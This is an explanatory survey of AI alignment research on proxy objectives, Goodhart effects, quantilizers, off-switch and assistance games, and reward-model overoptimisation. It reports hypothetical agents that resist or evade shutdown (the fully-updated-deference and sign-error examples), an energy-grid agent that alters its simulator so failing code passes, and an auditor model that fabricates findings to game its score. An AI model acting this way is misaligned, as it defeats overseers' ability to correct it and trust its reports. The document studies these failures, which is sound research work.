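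People could also replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot might destroy resources for a negligible gain in its score, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only in order to raise a mentioned one. Utility then improves if the person always puts the attributes to which it is most sensitive in the proxy and the robot does not move far between revisions. In the example, the sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b. At (1.5, 0.5) they are 0.67 and 2, so the person should tell the robot to maximise b instead. The robot then moves back towards (1, 1), where the sensitivities are equal and utility is as high as possible, and an attentive person stops it there.

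But the person had to know how much b mattered at each stage. Neth objects that someone who could measure every attribute and how much it matters would hardly need a proxy. He suggests stopping whenever things start to get worse, which requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling. Even that is difficult when harm appears late or has several possible causes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require that the robot not change the world faster than people can react, and that it not interfere with their revisions. Christiano's hope for a reward that improves along with the system depends on similar conditions. A recommender system can easily meet these conditions, but a system that could disable the world's AI hardware could probably violate both.

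### Objectives that score outcomes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study why very capable agents would be more dangerous than weak ones with the same objective. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes. A designer can use such an objective to reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, for instance by how closely they imitate a person's.

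In their model, a true reward r* assigns every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy reward r̂ before the agent has learned about its environment. The agent then learns everything about the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. The "contemporary value", V₀, is the best expected reward from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot running an untrained network follows such a policy, and it falls over, useless and harmless. The "primordial value", V̄, is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. Such an agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Marklund and colleagues take V̄ to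 be near zero and far below V₀. An agent's performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† set between the two.

The main theorem gives the least information a proxy must carry for the agent to reach the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, and the designer must supply at least that many bits. On the right, σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the unrelated objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures the difference between two coins that land heads with the probabilities shown. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the largest of these chances. Since the designer doesn't know beforehand which outcomes will be within reach, the proxy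 has to identify roughly 1/p safe ones for the designer to be confident that the agent can reach at least one.

If V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 and p = one in a billion, then D is about 4 bits and the designer needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger requirements. For a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. However, D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, so it can be much smaller than the length of a full description. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough to pick one out. The requirement reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

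The most important assumption is that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Real preferences are correlated across outcomes, so someone who learns that people dislike a blackout in January can guess how they would feel about one in February.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second theorem in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, but different groups remain independent, and p becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable group. They argue that this p could be just as small, for example in a predictable environment where the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That seems wrong for broad groups. An electricity company can't bring about one exact record of next year's events, but it can very probably bring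 about some record in which the power stays on. But the power also stays on in many terrible futures, so a group broad enough to be easy to reach may not be uniformly good. The theorem shows that designers can't convey their wishes one outcome at a time, but it leaves open whether an agent could learn them from a manageable number of examples.

Their energy-grid example shows how an agent's competence creates the danger. A utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, leaving the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that wrote random code would do little harm, since nobody would accept its changes. The company could forbid these tricks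 once it had identified them, but it could not forbid every trick a better agent might find.

Another theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents with limited capability. The agent maximises λ times its expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for departing from a harmless default, where λ represents optimisation pressure. If the default policies sometimes differ in their true value, then some proxy and some value of λ give an expected true reward above V₀, however few bits the designer can supply. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that λ, and the improvement may be tiny. Developers already limit optimisation pressure in roughly this way when they keep a language model close to its original behaviour during training or stop the training early.

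Marklund and colleagues write that their results cover any objective produced by modern development methods. They also note that current systems usually stop learning before deployment, so they do not explicitly maximise anything afterwards. Applying the theorem to such a system requires evidence that it behaves like a maximiser.

### Tests that a catastrophic objective can pass

Developers might hope to test an agent's values before deploying it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how strict such a test would have to be. Let f(x) be the value people give to a state x of the world, and g(x) the value the agent gives to it. Developers deploy the agent if g is close enough to f. The agent then optimises the world, making the states with the highest g more and more probable as its power grows. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic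 if this drives the expected value of f to its lowest possible level for every starting distribution and every method of optimisation.

The argument begins with a world of N states, each given a value between 0 and 1. An agent passes the test if its objective g differs from people's objective f in at most a fraction β of the states. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic g can pass whenever β is at least 1/N, by matching f everywhere except in the worst state and giving that state a value of 1. If β is below 1/N, only f itself passes.

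For example, suppose two trains are approaching a junction with two switches. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to turning one or the other, and 0 to turning both, which makes them crash. An agent that agreed about the first three settings but valued the crash at 1.0 would be right about three quarters of the settings and would still crash the trains. With twenty switches there are about a million settings, so even a test that allowed only one disagreement in a million would not be strict enough.

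It is harder for a catastrophic g to pass when people rate more states as perfect. If they rate m states as perfect and use at least three different values overall, a catastrophic g must also score all m perfect states lower than people do, so it can pass only if β is at least (m + 1)/N.

The problem is worse when the states fill a cube and f and g are continuous functions that take every value from 0 to 1. The test now requires that f and g differ by more than α with probability less than β. For every f and every positive α and β, there is a catastrophic g that passes. This g is f with a spike added at the worst state, narrow enough that the test almost never samples it.

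A small error everywhere would be harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves this for an agent choosing among a finite set of policies. Let H(π) be the true value of a policy π and S(π) its score, and suppose that they never differ by more than ε. If π_S has the highest score and π_H the highest true value, then

H(π_S) ≥ S(π_S) − ε ≥ S(π_H) − ε ≥ H(π_H) − 2ε

Maximising the score therefore achieves a true value within 2ε of the best possible. The spike can cause harm only because the test allows exceptions, and a powerful optimiser finds them. Testing a sample of cases can show that the error is small on average, but not that it is small everywhere. Bounding the error in every case would need a different kind of argument, such as the one Wentworth wanted from a True Name.

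A single error in the proxy can come from an ordinary confusion of means with ends, which seems less contrived than a spike at the worst possible state. A person who saves money for a house and then can't bear to spend it makes a similar mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either wait at a useful intermediate goal or move on to a final goal that gives a large reward M. After reaching the final goal, it must spend a very long time in a common state before it can try again. If the proxy is correct except that it also gives a reward of M/20 at the intermediate goal, the agent gets its highest average proxy reward by staying there forever.

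Cross and colleagues also consider a test that rules out the omissions studied by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. It guarantees that g rises with every attribute people care about, so g can be wrong only about how to trade one against another. That error can still be enough to cause harm. In the two-attribute example, a robot that maximised 19 ln a + ln b would count both attributes and still finish at (1.9, 0.1), the same bad state as before. Their theorem covers bounded sets of feasible states and depends on the states in which no attribute can be raised without lowering another. If people value any of these states at η or less, some g that passes the test will drive human value to η or below. For instance, a restaurant agent whose objective counts both meals served and customer satisfaction might serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The test does prevent pure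 waste, and a total catastrophe would require an oddly shaped set of feasible states.

All of these theorems show that at least one catastrophic objective passes the test, but not how likely training is to produce one. Concluding that the test is unsafe requires treating every objective that passes as a real possibility. An agent with the right values would certainly pass, so the likelihood ratio depends on how often an agent with catastrophic values would also pass, which the theorems don't establish. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict. Training seems to favour simple functions, which would make a narrow spike improbable. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, so turning this into a probability requires knowing which measure of simplicity fits training.

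*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the proxy's error as random instead of assuming the worst case. The result depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extremely good options. If extreme errors are rare enough, high scores still mostly indicate good options. As the tail of the error distribution becomes heavier, selecting harder for high scores becomes useless, then harmful, and in some cases catastrophic, with no limit to the expected loss. Researchers can easily measure ordinary errors, but which case applies depends on the rare extreme errors, which are the hardest to sample.

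### Quantilizers

If maximising is what makes a wrong objective dangerous, developers could build agents that don't maximise. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed one called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each of them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. No action can then become more than 1/q times as probable as it was under γ, so for any harm that is never negative,

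expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under γ

No other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

Suppose the laboratory trusts the proposals that its human researchers would write, of which one in 100,000 would cause a disaster if adopted. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 ranks these proposals by the panel's approval and picks one at random from the top 1%. At worst, that 1% contains every disastrous proposal, so the chance of picking one is at most one in 1,000, however badly the panel judges. A maximiser has no such limit, because the proposal that the panel most approves of might be disastrous.

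This guarantee depends on the distribution being as safe as the laboratory believes, and on training having produced a system that really samples from it. It doesn't depend on the objective being right or on any theory of agency. MIRI cautions that much depends on the choice of γ.

A quantilizer loses capability because the same factor of 1/q limits the probability of good outcomes as well as bad ones. If one human proposal in 1,000 would solve the laboratory's problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds a solution at most 10% of the time. Lowering q to 0.001 could in principle make success certain, but it raises the limit on the risk of disaster to 1%. More generally, if a fraction g of the trusted proposals are solutions and a fraction h are disasters, a chance s of success requires q to be at most g/s, so the limit on the risk of disaster is at least s × h/g.

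Quantilizers are therefore useful when people already find solutions much more often than they cause disasters. Aligning a system above the capability threshold may not meet this condition. If only one human proposal in a billion would work, q must be at most two in a billion for an even chance of success. The formula then gives an upper bound of 5,000 on the probability of disaster, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

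Taylor also showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, partly because the factors multiply. An agent that makes ten successive choices with q = 0.01 could make a particular sequence of actions up to 100¹⁰ times as probable as it was under γ, so the limit may not constrain a plan made of individually ordinary steps. The laboratory could restore the factor of 100 by having the agent quantilize over whole plans, but the agent would then do only about as well as someone who asked people for a hundred plans and picked the one with the highest score.

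## Assistance games, in which the machine is uncertain of its objective

The theorems on proxies and the guarantee for quantilizers both assume that somebody has specified a score. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes building machines without specifying one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three principles behind the proposal. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. If this worked, developers could expect outer alignment without being able to define what people want.

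### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the proposal precise. In their game, now usually called an assistance game, a person and a robot act in a shared world and both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each possible θ, and updates it by watching what the person does. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

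Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, has a machine watch an expert and infer which reward the expert is maximising. A robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own might see people making coffee and try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's goal is for the person to have coffee, and the person has a reason to teach it.

In one example, a person makes two items, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. If the person considered only their own two items, they would make two paperclips. The robot would infer a preference for paperclips and make 90 more, for a total value of 47.84. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that treats this choice as teaching infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each,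 for a total of 51.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues applied assistance games to shutdown. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In their game, the robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or defer to a person by proposing the action and letting them allow it or switch the robot off. They proved that if the person allows the action exactly when it would benefit them, deferring is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

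Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A perfect judge would allow the action only when it was good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the judge gives the wrong answer with probability e, some good actions are lost and some bad ones go ahead, and deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

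The robot therefore defers as long as e is below 0.4. As it learns more about the person, deferring gains it less.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot defers if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

In general, a robot that thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is more than a half, defers only if it thinks the person's probability of being wrong, e, is less than its own, 1 − p. This is often the right policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also considered making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, which would make it defer more but be less useful.

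A rational person can also judge poorly if they lack information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the machine may know things the person doesn't, and in optimal play it sometimes avoids shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the machine defer less.

Poor communication has a similar effect. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant mishears the answer more than about 1.2% of the time, booking at once is better.

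### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents MIRI's main objection. A robot that is uncertain about people's preferences could prevent them from shutting it down, study them until it had learned all it could, and then act on its conclusions. It would no longer have a reason to defer to them, because it would not expect to learn more from them.

The robot can resist before it has learned all this. Suppose the robot in the example is only 60% sure that the action is good, but it could block the switch and study the person until its chance of misjudging the action was d. That plan is worth 6 − 10d, or 5.9 if d is 1%, while deferring is worth 5.5 if the person errs 5% of the time. The robot therefore blocks the switch while it is still very uncertain, because it expects to learn enough to judge the action more reliably than the person. Hadfield-Menell and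 colleagues made the person's decision the robot's only source of information in their game, but they noted that a robot with other sources might disable the switch and consult those first.

If the robot learned the person's true preferences, its refusal to shut down would serve the person. The danger is that its way of learning leads it to the wrong preferences. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to consult people only about the colour, so once they have answered, it kills them and makes red paperclips.

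*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming error could have this effect. In one of its games, the robot has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. With the error, an action that would leave the person 50 worse off looks like a gain of 54. The faulty robot expects to gain at least 2 from the action whatever the person wants, so nothing the person does can change its decision, and it ignores an order to shut down. Programming the robot to obey that order unconditionally fixed the problem, until Carey gave it a way to avoid the situations in which the person could give the order. He argues that a shutdown button exists for cases where every other safeguard has failed, so it should not depend on a correct reward function.

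### Russell's replies

Russell answered the objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky published by Astral Codex Ten. He said that MIRI's example works only if the designers choose an absurd prior that gives zero probability to everything except paperclips in various colours. A machine with a broad prior would narrow it gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. He also treated "keep observing" as one more action the machine could propose. If the machine weren't sure that people would allow it, it would let them decide, and if continuing to observe were guaranteed to be harmless, nobody would have a reason to object.

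Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops deferring once further evidence is no longer worth obtaining, even if it is still uncertain, and then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. The worked numbers support him. Russell's claim that the machine asks permission unless it is certain of the answer holds when e, the judge's error rate, is zero. But with a judge who errs 5% of the time, the robot stops asking once it is 95% sure.

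Russell also argued that the prior need not include people's exact preferences. If the machine maximised a utility function only 0.1% different from the true one, people would get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided. The argument is roughly right if "0.1% different" means that the two functions are close for every possible outcome, but the theorem of Cross and colleagues shows that it can fail badly if the functions merely agree about 99.9% of outcomes.

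Russell also replied to the complaint that a rule for learning preferences is as hard to get right as the preferences themselves. He compared the problem to being asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number. Writing down a method for finding square roots and proving it correct is real progress, he argued, even if nobody has computed the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences. But he expected any rule that people can currently state to settle on something far from human values, and he expected the resulting machine to prevent anyone from correcting the rule.

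Astral Codex Ten concluded that the two men disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. A broad prior makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because a machine could consider every possible set of values and still go wrong if it were mistaken about how values lead to behaviour.

### Wrong models of how people err

Suppose the research agent from the earlier examples is trying to learn what its panel wants. It shows the panel pairs of proposals, one sound but plainly written and the other flawed but persuasive. The panel wants sound methods, but it misses the flaws and picks the persuasive proposal 70% of the time. The agent assumes that the panel picks what it wants 90% of the time.

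Each choice of a persuasive proposal then multiplies the odds that the panel cares more about style than soundness by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each choice of a sound one divides them by 9. After ten pairs, seven of them won by the persuasive proposal, the odds have shifted towards style by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. After twenty pairs with the same proportions, the factor is about 43 million. If the panel then told the agent that it wants only sound methods, and the agent treated this as 99-to-1 evidence for soundness, the agent would still favour style by more than 400,000 to 1 and would conclude that the panel had misspoken.

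With a better model of the panel's mistakes, the same evidence would support the opposite conclusion. If the agent knew that a panel wanting soundness would pick persuasive proposals 70% of the time, and one wanting style 90% of the time, the first ten choices would favour soundness over style by nearly 5 to 1.

More data of this kind would not reveal the relevant error in the agent's model. The agent might notice that the panel chose persuasive proposals 70% of the time rather than 90%, and adjust the error rate it assumes for the panel. But a panel that wanted style and erred 30% of the time would make the same choices as one that wanted soundness and erred 70% of the time. To tell them apart, the agent needs an assumption about which mistakes people make, or another kind of evidence, such as what the panel says after someone points out a flaw.

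Common models of human behaviour are much simpler than people. Skalse and Abate (2022) discuss three in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, people always choose the best action. In the second, called Boltzmann rationality, they make mistakes at random but make worse ones less often. In the third, called causal entropy maximisation, they pursue reward while keeping their behaviour as random as possible.

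*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that none of the three models of human behaviour is robust to small departures from the behaviour it assumes, so a person who nearly fits the model may have very different preferences from those the machine infers. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that guaranteeing accurate inferences about real people may be prohibitively difficult, since every model of them will contain some error. These results rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that a typical small error in the model does much harm.

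### Assistance games at larger scale

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a version of Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see, in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Both gain a point when either correctly places or removes a block, and both lose one when either makes a mistake.

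A standard reinforcement-learning method failed. The assistant didn't know the goal, so it mostly lost points by building and learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then extended AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by planning ahead. Their version also predicts the blueprint and the person's next actions, and plans using both predictions.

Training the assistant required a simulated person. Simulations that assumed people pursue their goals nearly optimally predicted real behaviour poorly. One of them finished 97% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. The simulation chosen for training combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 building sessions, and it finished 44%.

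Working with this simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the person's block placements and removals from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper cut them only to 241. Real people rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. The new assistant also learned from corrections, so when someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

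*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to language models. Its assistant, REVOIR, lists several guesses about what the user wants and simulates answers to possible questions. It asks a question only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden of asking. On cooking tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. When users could correct its answers afterwards, it asked less often, as the theory predicts. Language models simulated all the users. Ordinary reasoning models did not show the same judgement about when to ask, and generally asked for less clarification when they reasoned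 more.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) exactly solves games in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for repeated games that approach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

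This work answers the old objection that assistance games are too hard to solve. It provides much less evidence about human values, because the experimenters knew the right answer. In Minecraft, the training program had the blueprint and could score every block. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with one model playing a person who has a written task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated person unless it also fooled the judge, but the judge's verdict would be another proxy.

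Other approaches avoid inferring goals altogether. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant trained to help people reach situations where they have many choices. When helping with code, for example, it writes the predictable parts and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. This method needs no model of how people err in pursuing their goals, but having many choices is only a proxy for what people want.

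### Whether the proposal still needs a theory

The off-switch theorem assumes a model of agency for both players. The robot is an ideal maximiser of expected utility, of the kind that coherence theorems describe, and the person has stable preferences and acts on them with errors of a known kind. Neth questions the assumption about the robot. The theorem relies on the principle that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, which holds for agents that are certain they will update exactly by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable, and a sensible machine would allow for faults in its own reasoning. It can sometimes be rational for such a machine to refuse free information, so it may have no reason to consult the person. Machines that give extra weight to the worst case can also prefer to refuse it.

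Developers also have to build a machine that resembles the robot in the theorem. Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to give a deep-learning system this kind of uncertainty about its goal. Russell replies that programs such as AlphaZero combine learning with a search procedure that people wrote. The Minecraft assistant partly supports Russell's reply, since it explicitly represents its uncertainty and uses it to plan. However, its designers could describe every possible goal as an arrangement of blocks.

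The proposal therefore requires an account of how human values show in behaviour instead of a definition of those values. Such an account may well be easier to give, and researchers could base much of it on data. But Laidlaw and colleagues could measure how people departed from their goals because they had assigned the goals themselves. Researchers can do the same for other small tasks. They would then have to assume that people err in similar ways about larger matters, where nobody can assign the goals.

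Watching a machine defer would not test that assumption. In the worked example, a robot that is 60% sure defers to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, provided it can't learn more by other means. It defers whether or not its model of people will eventually lead it to their real values, so the likelihood ratio for observed deference is close to one. A better test would be to give the machine a lot of evidence about people whose goals the experimenters know and whose mistakes its designers did not anticipate, and then check whether it still accepts correction.

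## Experiments on reward models and on agents that seek reward

Developers train most current language models partly on scores from a reward model rather than through assistance games. A reward model is a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. Its score is a proxy, and researchers can measure how it diverges from its target as optimisation pressure rises. If the measurements followed a reliable trend, developers could predict, without a theory of agency, when an objective would fail.

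### Over-optimising a reward model

To build a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then adjust the network until its scores, r, predict the choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores two points more than its rival should therefore win about 88% of the time.

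Developers can optimise against these scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the developers keep the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, they change the model to make it more likely to write high-scoring answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how both methods affect the quality of answers. Asking people to judge so many answers would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters scored their quality instead. The gold model also labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score along the way.

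Their measure of optimisation was the KL divergence, which shows how far the optimised model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the original model's. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score starts at zero, the results fitted two simple curves:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)

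reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

Here a describes the early gain from optimisation and b describes how quickly the gain wears off. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the first curve peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. In numbers of answers, that looks like this:

| Answers sampled (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
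| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The proxy's score rises with each row of the table. With the same a and b, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks when d is about 20 and returns to zero when d is about 55. The real coefficients differ between the methods, and reinforcement learning covers much more distance for the same gain, so d can't be used to compare the two methods.

Random error in the proxy cannot alone explain the decline in the true score. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality of an answer plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the true score would then rise half as much as the proxy's, and it would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length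 has stopped helping. They compare this to the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

### What the curves can predict

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000. The formula held, so this was a successful advance prediction, although it extended the data by only about 30% in terms of d. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which made it possible to predict the highest gold score a proxy of a given size would allow. A developer with such curves would know roughly when to stop optimising.

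Small errors in the fit matter more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. The reinforcement learning peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). If the true b is 0.20 rather than the fitted 0.25, this peak moves from about 20 to about 55, while the best-of-n peak moves only from 2 to 2.5.

One result from Gao and colleagues seems encouraging for more capable systems. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the distance at which its gold score peaked and the gap between its proxy and gold scores were almost the same. However, they tried only two sizes, and neither model could manipulate the proxy on purpose. They warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

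Some methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimise, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits their results too, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but had no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer one. In a simplified model, they prove that M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K cannot improve the average answer by more than

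σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among answers and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They recommend letting K grow in step with ln(pM), because optimising harder than that risks exploiting the proxy's errors. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score rose with the square root of ln M, and the fit explained 97 to 99% of the variation when the labels were free of noise.

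The limit grows very slowly. Doubling it requires quadrupling ln(1 + 2pM), so a laboratory with 1,000 relevant comparisons would need about eight trillion. If the laboratory's language model would write a sound alignment method once in a billion attempts, making it write one reliably would take a KL divergence of at least ln(10⁹), or about 21. The number of comparisons would limit the gain unless the laboratory had hundreds of millions of relevant ones. The proof assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise from one answer to others, but in the experiments their gains still grew about as slowly as the law implies.

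### A judge better than people

In all of these experiments, the researchers could use the gold model to score any answer, however far optimisation had gone. The laboratory with the research agent can measure the gap between a reward model and its panel, but not the gap between the panel's ratings and soundness, because it has no better judge than the panel. Gao and colleagues call this second gap, between the labels and what people want, the main limitation of their work.

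A curve fitted to the panel's ratings would look the same whether or not the panel was right about soundness, so it has a likelihood ratio of about one. The laboratory might argue that people fall short of the truth in much the same way that a small reward model falls short of a large one, and take the shape of the curve from that comparison. This argument may be right, but the curve is not evidence for it.

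Developers can sometimes create the known answers they need to check a reward. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings looked or by pass or fail on models with planted faults. The auditor exploited both scores by manufacturing alarming findings or narrating conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model was more robust, and adding models with no planted fault kept false alarms low. Rosu and Wang could check all this because they had planted the faults, but developers cannot supply a known answer to a problem that nobody has solved.

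Christiano's hope for a judge that improves along with the agent also has a counterpart in the formulas. Suppose developers collect fresh labels and train a new reward model k times during a run of reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues calculate that this adds

b d ln k

to the final gold score. At d = 20 in the earlier example, the score is about 5 with one reward model and about 16.5 with ten in succession. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, so the tenth set of labels has to be as good as the first, even though the agent producing the answers has become more capable. For a system near the capability threshold, that is the assumption most in doubt.

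### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers often add a KL divergence penalty to the reward, hoping to keep the model close to behaviour they trust. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that such a penalty can fail completely. As in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, the outcome depends on how heavy-tailed the error distribution is.

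Suppose that under the original model the reward's error exceeds E with probability 1/E², so about one answer in a trillion has an error above a million. Suppose also that the optimised model writes such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Its expected reward is then at least 1,000 higher, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.02 because so few answers have changed, so it incurs almost no penalty. If errors are unrelated to quality, the new answers are no better than the old ones.

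If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same trick requires a KL divergence of about 500 million, because an error of a million is extremely unlikely under the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this light-tailed case, relaxing the penalty lets the true utility of the best policy grow without limit.

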